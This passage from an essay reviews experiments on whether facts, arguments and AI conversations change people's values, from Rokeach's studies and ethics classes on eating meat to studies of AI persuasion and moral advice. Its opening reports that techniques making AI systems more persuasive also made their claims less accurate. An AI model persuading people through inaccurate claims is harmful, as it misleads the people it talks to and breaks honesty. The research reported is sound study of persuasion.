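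If people's policy views depend largely on beliefs about consequences, we would expect factual claims to change those views. The claims didn't have to be true to do this, since a false belief about what a policy will do can change someone's view of it as easily as a true one. The methods that made the AI systems more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, worked less well than simply telling the AI to be persuasive. Moral reframing relies on values people already have, so this result doesn't show that facts matter more than values, and it is little evidence about whether an argument could give people new ones.

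Newer systems are even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people, including champion debaters. The debaters moved opinions on British policies by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by about 13. The difference seems to come from how much information an AI can provide, because the AI did no better than coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

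Of the people who began by opposing a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI. This would be very surprising if all of them had opposed it because of an end that no fact about the policy could affect. But some may have opposed it only weakly. Someone who moves from 45 to 58 on the scale, for example, goes from opposing a policy to supporting it without changing her mind very much.

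People's actions may show what they care about better than their ratings do. In the same research, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. A donor may have started to care about children she had ignored, or she may always have cared about them and now believe her money will help.

Facts seem to be better at changing people's attitudes than at making them act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that how much people said they had learned correlated closely with how much their attitudes changed (0.85), but not with how much their behaviour changed (−0.16). Giving people information about an issue was one of the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. Perhaps the information changed their minds about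 what would work without making them care more about the problem. Or they may have cared a great deal but thought that petitions were useless.

None of these experiments measured ends. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) came closer by using a version of Schwartz's questionnaire. The researchers asked 200 American adults to give advice on other people's dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner didn't want to live. Some participants first discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told not to recommend a decision or argue for any values. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations that the same AI systems had written.

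People who had the conversations then gave more importance to personal values, especially achievement and power, than people who had read the list. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, and it had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which people considered without an AI.

That brief shift was at least as large as the average change that Pop and David found after major life events. The ten-minute conversation probably affected which values people had in mind when they answered, since it is unlikely that it changed what they wanted from life and that they changed back shortly afterwards. Researchers who measure values only once, straight after giving people information, could easily mistake this effect for a change in terminal values. A delayed measurement helps. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues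 (2026) found an effect after two weeks, but it was on moral verdicts about particular cases.

### When values change beliefs

In *Motivated political reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck (2021) tested whether people's values affect what they believe the facts are, whereas the experiments described so far tested whether facts affect what people favour. They recruited a representative sample of at least 1,500 Americans and published their hypotheses in advance, so that they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

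Researchers wrote a factual statement and a moral statement about each of six topics, including migration, abortion and animal welfare. For animal welfare, the factual statement was "Animals feel less pain than humans" and the moral one was "It is wrong to eat animals". One group rated only how likely the factual statements were to be true. Another group first said how much they agreed with the moral statements, then rated the factual ones.

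Neither group learned anything new, and their factual beliefs were similar overall. But the beliefs of people on the left and right were nearly twice as far apart in the group that answered the moral questions first. On average, people on each side had moved towards what their side tends to believe.

Barron and colleagues also gave some people a financial reason to change their beliefs. Participants could divide a few dollars between themselves and a charity, and one group knew this when they rated the statements. Someone who wanted to keep the money could have made that easier by deciding that animals feel little pain. People didn't distort their beliefs this way. The researchers think this suggests that deeply held values have a stronger influence than small sums of money.

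The result can be interpreted in other ways. The researchers reminded people of a moral dispute without changing anyone's values, and the reminder may also have made people think of which party they belonged to. Party loyalty would then explain the wider gap as well as values do. The moral statements also weren't necessarily about terminal values. Someone may think it is wrong to eat animals only because they care about suffering and believe that animals feel a lot of pain.

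Still, the result makes it harder to separate beliefs from ends in practice. In the expected-utility model, how much someone wants an outcome has no effect on how likely she thinks it is. If real people's values affect their beliefs, a change in policy views that follows a change in beliefs may have begun with their values.

The man who supports the death penalty, for example, may find the research on deterrence unconvincing because he wants murderers to die. This would not refute the stability claim, and it could even help explain why ends last, since people who can adjust their beliefs to suit their ends are under less pressure to change those ends. The influence of values on beliefs also has limits, since the people in the gun experiment learned many unwelcome facts for a few dollars. But a researcher can't find out whether the facts about deterrence would change this man's ends until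 he accepts those facts, and his ends may prevent him from accepting them.

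## Can an argument aimed at a value change that value?

A man who wants murderers to suffer may not care whether executions deter anyone, so research on deterrence gives him no reason to change his mind. But we could argue with him about the wish itself, for instance by asking why he thinks it is good when murderers suffer and bad when anyone else does. If the empirical version of the stability claim is true, he could lose that argument and still want murderers to suffer. Psychologists have tested arguments aimed at values since the 1960s, at first by looking at how students ranked freedom and equality. More recently, philosophers have tested such arguments by looking at what their students eat.

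### Freedom for whom?

Milton Rokeach, whose survey asks people to rank 18 "terminal" values, also tried to change those rankings by a method he called self-confrontation. According to Brown's *Attitude Change and Values* (1972), he told college students that by ranking freedom high and equality low, they had shown that they valued freedom for themselves but not for other people. He added that the gap between the two rankings was widest among people who opposed civil rights.

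None of this was about what equality leads to, so a student who sincerely moved equality up her list had not merely found a new means to an old end. But she may have wanted everyone to be free all along and assumed that the word "freedom" covered that. In that case she had learned something about her ranking, but her ends had not changed.

A student may also have guessed which answer Rokeach wanted. This demand effect, as psychologists call it, is a serious worry here because few students would enjoy being compared with opponents of civil rights. A lasting change is harder to explain this way. In *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, Hollen used a persuasive message to change how important people considered "a world of beauty", and the change held a month later. Hollen also mentions earlier studies in which changes lasted a year or more. Still, a student who remembers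 being embarrassed by the survey may also remember which answers would avoid that embarrassment next time.

Brown tested two variations of Rokeach's message. One had no effect. The other raised students' ranking of equality over six weeks but didn't change their attitudes to civil rights. If the students had come to want equality for its own sake, their support for civil rights laws should have grown too, since those laws were an obvious way to get more equality. But perhaps many of them already supported the laws as strongly as they could.

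Another hypothesis from the 1970s was that self-confrontation can change a value only in a direction that fits how people already see themselves. A student who thinks of herself as fair might rank equality higher after hearing that her ranking looks selfish, but no similar message would persuade her to rank it lower. If so, the method relies on her existing end of being a fair person. Her concern for equality might still become a new terminal value, as surgery did for Kate.

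Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube (1984) tried the method on television in *The great American values test* and reported that it could influence behaviour as well as beliefs. The programme lasted half an hour and was a "made-for-research TV movie" (AAPOR, 2024). Behaviour is better evidence of people's values than a ranking, because it usually involves giving something up. But people choose whether to watch a programme about values, so viewers may already differ from non-viewers.

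*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) describes a more recent version, in which the psychologist Gregory Maio and colleagues showed 175 British students a made-up ranking, supposedly from their peers, that put a particular group of values first. Students compared it with their own ranking, read a short essay about why those values matter and wrote about why their peers might hold them. They then rated those values higher and the opposing values lower, as we would expect from Schwartz's circle. The essay may have convinced them, or they may have wanted to fit in. They may also have reasoned that if most of their peers cared about something, it was probably worth caring about.

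### Values with few reasons behind them

People who are sure that equality matters often find it hard to explain why. Maio and James Olson proposed that people hold many of their values as truisms, which are beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone questions them. Because people rarely have to defend these values, they have little need to collect reasons for them.

Hume would have expected people to lack reasons for their ends. In his example, a man who exercises can't say why he hates pain. Hume took this as a sign that reason has nothing to do with such wants. Maio and Olson thought that the lack of reasons makes a value easier to change, because a person who starts looking for reasons has none to keep her from changing her mind.

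Russo and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 77, 138 and 144 students. Some students wrote about why values such as equality and helpfulness were or weren't important to them, while others wrote about why they liked or disliked various drinks. The researchers report that the students who had thought about their values came to rate concern for others as more important, even though nobody had told them anything new. However, a student looking for reasons to value equality may well have thought of its effects, such as fewer riots. She would then have rated it higher partly as a means.

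In a later experiment, Maio, Olson and a colleague had 75 students read an essay attacking equality. Those who had first written reasons for or against equality rated equality 0.57 standard deviations higher after reading the essay than those who hadn't. This suggests that the essay could persuade people who had no reasons ready. But writing the reasons may also have raised students' opinion of equality by itself, as it did in the earlier experiments.

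Kevin Blankenship and colleagues reasoned that people build up arguments for their opinions about affirmative action but not for the value of equality behind them, so attacking the value might be a good way to change their view of the policy. They gave 148 students a message against either affirmative action or equality. Students who read the attack on equality became less favourable to equality and less sure of their opinion of it. In another experiment, 82 students read either a message arguing that equality was of little use to society or a message about something else, and the attack had the same effect.

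A message about how useful equality is to society treats equality as a means. Students who liked equality less after reading the message behaved as the stability claim predicts, at least if they believed it. To attack equality as an end, the researchers would have had to grant that it has good effects but argue that it is worth nothing in itself.

The levelling-down objection is an argument of this kind. If half the people in a town are blind, blinding the other half would make the town more equal but would be good for nobody. A woman who thinks this over may decide that she doesn't value equality for its own sake. She already knew what blindness was, so no fact about consequences changed her mind. Yet she may conclude that she never valued equality in itself and had cared about the people at the bottom all along. Greenberg came to a similar conclusion about his own values, and in both cases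 it is hard to tell whether the person's ends changed or only their beliefs about those ends.

### How long do the changes last?

Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, from 14 articles published between 1998 and 2019, in which researchers tried to change values on Schwartz's list. Most participants were students, and most experiments aimed to make people care more about others. The experiments generally succeeded, with mostly small to medium effects. But failed experiments are less likely to be published, as the reviewers acknowledge, and only two of the studies could show whether a change had lasted.

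In the more convincing of the two studies, Sharon Arieli and colleagues gave Israeli students a half-hour exercise. The students read evidence about the benefits of helping others, ticked off kind things they had done, described one of them and wrote an essay to persuade other people that kindness matters. They came to rate concern for others about 0.5 SD higher. In a separate experiment with 58 students, the effect was still 0.43 SD four weeks later. In the other study, people in Japan imagined how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. Their ratings rose at first, but after three months only three values were still higher: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. When many values are tested, a few can be expected to stay higher by chance, and the reviewers suspect that Japanese politics at the time may also have contributed.

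Many of the experiments contained no argument. People rated helping others as more important after thinking about their own death or remembering a time when a parent comforted them. Teenagers rated nature and other people as more important after watching scenes from the film *Into the Wild*. If ratings can rise without an argument, a rise after someone reads one is weak evidence that it convinced her. She may just have had the value on her mind, like the people whose priorities shifted for only one dilemma after they talked to an AI system.

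One experiment is harder to explain as a change in beliefs about means. Paul Bain and colleagues told some people that a value such as helpfulness or ambition is part of human nature, and others that it is a product of society. People rated the values as more important when they believed them to be part of human nature. That belief is about a factual matter, but it concerns where a value comes from rather than what it leads to. The man who disliked playing cards learned something similar about his distaste. However, the researchers measured the ratings only once, straight afterwards.

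### A class on eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether philosophy classes change behaviour. Ethics teachers have more time with students than most experimenters have with participants, and students must decide whether to act on what they learn each time they buy lunch. Peter Singer, who is famous for arguing against eating meat, expected students to buy less of it, as did Bradford Cokelet. Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

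They studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. In one week of the term, about half read an article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could also watch an 11-minute film that included footage of factory farms. The rest read and discussed an article by Singer about giving to charity.

About a week later, 43 percent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others. The researchers also obtained receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 percent of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 percent among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52 percent among the rest.

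Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students seem to have bought a little less meat, and they were still doing so several weeks later. In a second test, students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and the same share of each group, 10 percent, used them for a meal without meat. Only a third of the students redeemed their vouchers, so this test could easily have missed a small effect.

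In the original study, all the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, and some told their students so. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, therefore repeated the study with 730 students and with teaching assistants who mostly ate meat. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 percent at the start of term to 54 percent after the class, but there was no comparison group for opinions. Among 113 students from the class, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 42 percent, and the drop was about the same whether or not their teaching assistant was a vegetarian. Meat buying did not change in a comparison group of 226 students who had not taken the class.

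Students may not keep this up for long. In another experiment, 215 economics students at a different Californian college heard either about inequality or about meat's effects on the climate and health. Among those who heard about meat, the share of meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, but it had almost returned to its earlier level by the end of the academic year. These students had learned facts about consequences and had not discussed whether animals' pain matters, so the result doesn't show how long the effect of Rachels's argument would last.

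### Which premise changed their minds?

Rachels's argument has three premises:

1. "It is wrong to cause pain unless there is a good enough reason."
2. Modern meat production causes animals a great deal of pain.
3. Enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason for causing that much pain.

Few students would have rejected the first premise before the class. Anyone who would be angry to see a man kick his dog already accepts it for at least some animals.

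The second premise is a factual claim. A student who had imagined hens living in a farmyard learns how the chickens in her sandwiches are raised, and switches to cheese. She still dislikes needless suffering as she did before, but she now has a new instrumental value, avoiding meat, as the stability claim predicts.

The third premise is different, because no fact about farms can settle how much animal suffering the pleasure of eating meat justifies. Suppose another student knew all about factory farming and thought that the taste was reason enough to eat meat. After the discussion, he thinks it isn't. He may have come to care more about the animals, which would be a change in his ends. Or he may already have enjoyed bacon and disliked cruelty, but never weighed one against the other.

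Schwitzgebel and his colleagues believe most of their students had already heard some arguments about vegetarianism, which leaves less for the second premise to explain. But someone can know that people object to factory farms without knowing what happens in them. We could tell these possibilities apart by describing a farm to students before the class and asking whether they would buy meat from it. Students who said no, but ate meat because they didn't believe farms were like that, would have needed only the facts.

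In the second study, half of the students had to watch the film or leave the room, and the other half never saw it. If the argument had worked by showing students how animals live, we would expect the film to help. But it made no clear difference to their opinions. Afterward, 51 percent of those who saw it thought that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 56 percent of those who didn't. The share of all purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 21 percent among students who saw the film and from 30 to 25 percent among the others, though with so few students the difference may be chance. If the difference is real, the film affected what students wanted to eat more than what they thought was right, which Hume and Sinhababu would attribute to its vividness.

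In both studies, students' views on factory-farmed meat were only loosely related to what they bought. In the first, the correlation between thinking it unethical and buying it was −0.13. In the second, 20 percent of purchases by students who thought it unethical contained meat, compared with 26 percent of purchases by other students. Callard's distinction between believing that something is valuable and wanting it fits these students well, since many of them seem to have accepted Rachels's conclusion and still wanted meat.

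Schwitzgebel and colleagues also asked about casual sex and illegal music downloads, and the two groups in the first study gave similar answers. So the class on meat doesn't seem to have made students stricter about morality in general. But neither topic involves animals, so these answers don't show whether students came to care more about animals for their own sake. Students who had should also have become more opposed to practices the class never covered, such as whipping racehorses.

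Singer's article argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. In the one unexpected result, students who read it were 0.25 SD less inclined to give up expensive luxuries than students who had read about meat. The argument may have annoyed them, but they may also have learned how much Singer was asking for, since he counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. A student could care about poor children as much as before and still be less willing to make a sacrifice once she knew its size.

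### Trusting intuition less

Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, compared 137 students taking a term-long moral philosophy course at Princeton with 62 students who weren't taking it. At the beginning and end of the term, both groups used a seven-point scale to rate how right or wrong various things were, including eating meat, the death penalty and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. They also rated how much each judgement relied on intuition or emotion, and how much on deliberation.

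The philosophy students' views changed more than the other students' did, by about a quarter of a point on average. They changed most on meat and luxuries and hardly at all on abortion. The researchers saw no change on seatbelt laws and vaccine mandates, which the course ran out of time to cover. The philosophy students had chosen the course, so they may have been readier to change their minds, but the researchers found no clear differences between the groups in open-mindedness or starting views.

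By the end, the philosophy students said that they relied more on deliberation and less on intuition. Oktar and colleagues found that those who deliberated more had become more confident, but had not changed their views more than other students. Views changed more among students who had come to rely less on intuition. The researchers suggest that arguments work by giving people reasons to doubt their gut reactions.

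A student who has always felt comfortable eating meat may decide that she feels this way only because everyone around her eats it. She would then have lost a reason for thinking that eating meat is all right, but she wouldn't necessarily care more about pigs.

The connection was weak, however. When a student's reliance on intuition fell by one point on the seven-point scale, her view changed by only about 0.04 points more. The change in view may also have caused the drop in reliance on intuition, rather than the reverse, because someone who has changed her mind about the death penalty can hardly say that she has always felt her new view in her gut.

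### Advice with and without reasons

If arguments change people's moral views because of the reasons in them, advice with good reasons should persuade more than advice with none. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. Participants rated what he should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one.

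In the first of three experiments, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o. Those who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 14 points more selfish than those who read unselfish advice. It made no difference whether the researchers said the advice came from an AI or from a man with a PhD in philosophy. In the second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI system for help with other problems. It gave some of them sensible answers and others absurd ones, such as dancing every day to improve teamwork. Its later advice about the dilemma was equally persuasive in both groups.

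The third experiment, with 663 people, used only selfish advice and varied the reasons for it:

- Some people read good reasons, such as what the man could do with another $100.
- Others read a bare recommendation, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma.
- The rest read ridiculous reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply.

People who received the AI's advice with good reasons or no reasons became about 8 points more selfish on average, and the good reasons did not increase the effect. People who read ridiculous reasons became about 7 points less selfish. Landes and colleagues conclude that people mostly deferred to the AI as long as nothing in its advice looked obviously wrong.

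This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the British experiments, in which AI systems persuaded people more when the systems gave more facts. Those conversations were about public policies, and most people don't know much about what a policy would do. Everyone who read about the laptop already knew that $300 is more than $200 and how an uncle might feel about a broken promise, so the "good reasons" told them little that they couldn't have thought of themselves. Even people who got no reasons read a summary that mentioned the better offer. The result shows that people can change a moral judgement without a new reason, but it doesn't show that reasons never matter.

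It also doesn't show that anyone's ends changed. If a woman takes the AI's recommendation as a sign that selling online is acceptable, she has changed her mind about what the man may do, but she may care about keeping promises, and about her own uncle, as much as before.

### From dogs to pigs

Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, think psychologists have underestimated moral reasoning because they picture it as someone reading an argument alone and changing her mind on the spot. They compare moral arguments to avocado trees, which take years to bear fruit. Their main example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American church notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals. She left in 2012, after years of debating people on Twitter who pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs. By her own account, she listened because they were friendly,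 but might never have changed her mind without their arguments.

She may have joined the pickets because she thought God required it. If so, the arguments could have changed her behaviour by changing her beliefs about what God wants. Kumar and May raise this problem themselves with the example of someone who turns against the death penalty after learning how many innocent people are convicted. They accept that a corrected factual belief could explain the change, and ask whether reasoning can do more than correct such beliefs.

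Their best candidate for such an argument is what they call consistency reasoning, which means treating like cases alike. For example, a woman loves dogs and would never support anyone who treated them cruelly, but she buys bacon. A friend asks her what the difference is between dogs and pigs. She answers that dogs are intelligent, and the friend tells her a story about how clever pigs are. Unable to find a difference that matters, she starts to care what happens to pigs.

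Suppose a woman who cares about dogs learns that pigs are intelligent. This fact isn't about means, because being kind to pigs does nothing for dogs. If she now minds when pigs suffer, even when nobody she knows will ever hear of it, she has a new concern. Someone who thinks terminal values are stable could say that she always cared about intelligent animals and has only now discovered that pigs are among them. We could check by asking how she felt about other intelligent animals, such as octopuses and crows. If she had never thought about them, it is more natural to say that her concern for dogs has spread to pigs.

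Consistency alone didn't require this. As with the woman who generalised her concern about suffering, she could have made her attitudes consistent by caring less about dogs. She could also have said that she loves dogs because they live with us, not because they are intelligent. So the argument could give her a new end without showing that she would have been irrational to refuse it. This would count against the empirical version of the stability claim but not the rational version.

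Kumar and May think that the same kind of reasoning helped to change attitudes to gay people. Many people discovered that a friend or relative they already admired was gay. They saw nothing wrong with that person, and concluded that there was nothing wrong with gay strangers either. Some may have given up a false belief, such as that gay people are dangerous, while others may have felt only disgust and then lost it. It is hard to know how much of the change came from reasoning and how much from affection, since the people who had the new evidence were also close to the person it came from.

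Experiments give their case some support, though the effects are small. People who read a philosophical argument for helping the global poor pledged slightly more of a possible bonus to charity than people who read nothing or something unrelated. In another study, people read about a surgeon who kills one patient to give his organs to five others, and afterward they agreed less strongly that we should always do whatever saves the most lives. The story contains no new information about the world. It reminded readers that they also care about not killing people, so they qualified a principle they had accepted too quickly.

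### What about people who study ethics for a living?

Professional ethicists have read more moral arguments than almost anyone. If such arguments changed what people want, we might expect ethicists to behave differently from their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have compared the two groups in many areas, including voting, returning library books, answering students' emails, giving blood and keeping in touch with their mothers. On the whole, ethicists behaved no better than other professors.

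The findings on meat are more mixed. Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but reported eating it about as often. But Kumar and May describe meat as the one area where ethicists behave differently.

Kumar and May reply that few ethicists write about library books or emails, so we shouldn't expect their work to affect how they handle either. This answer is fair for emails but weaker for charity, which ethicists have debated for decades. Kumar and May also suggest that philosophers are unusually good at finding excuses, so an ethicist who wants to eat meat can probably think of a better argument for it than his students can.

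Other explanations could reconcile the findings about professors with those about the students who bought less meat. People tend to eat and give much as their friends and colleagues do, and many of an ethicist's colleagues work in other fields. A student, however, may leave a class discussion thinking that half of her classmates are about to give up meat. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested that ethicists may have changed as undergraduates, when they first met these arguments, and changed little since. To test this, researchers would have to follow students for years after a class. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to track students' purchases for a year or more, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented them from collecting the data.
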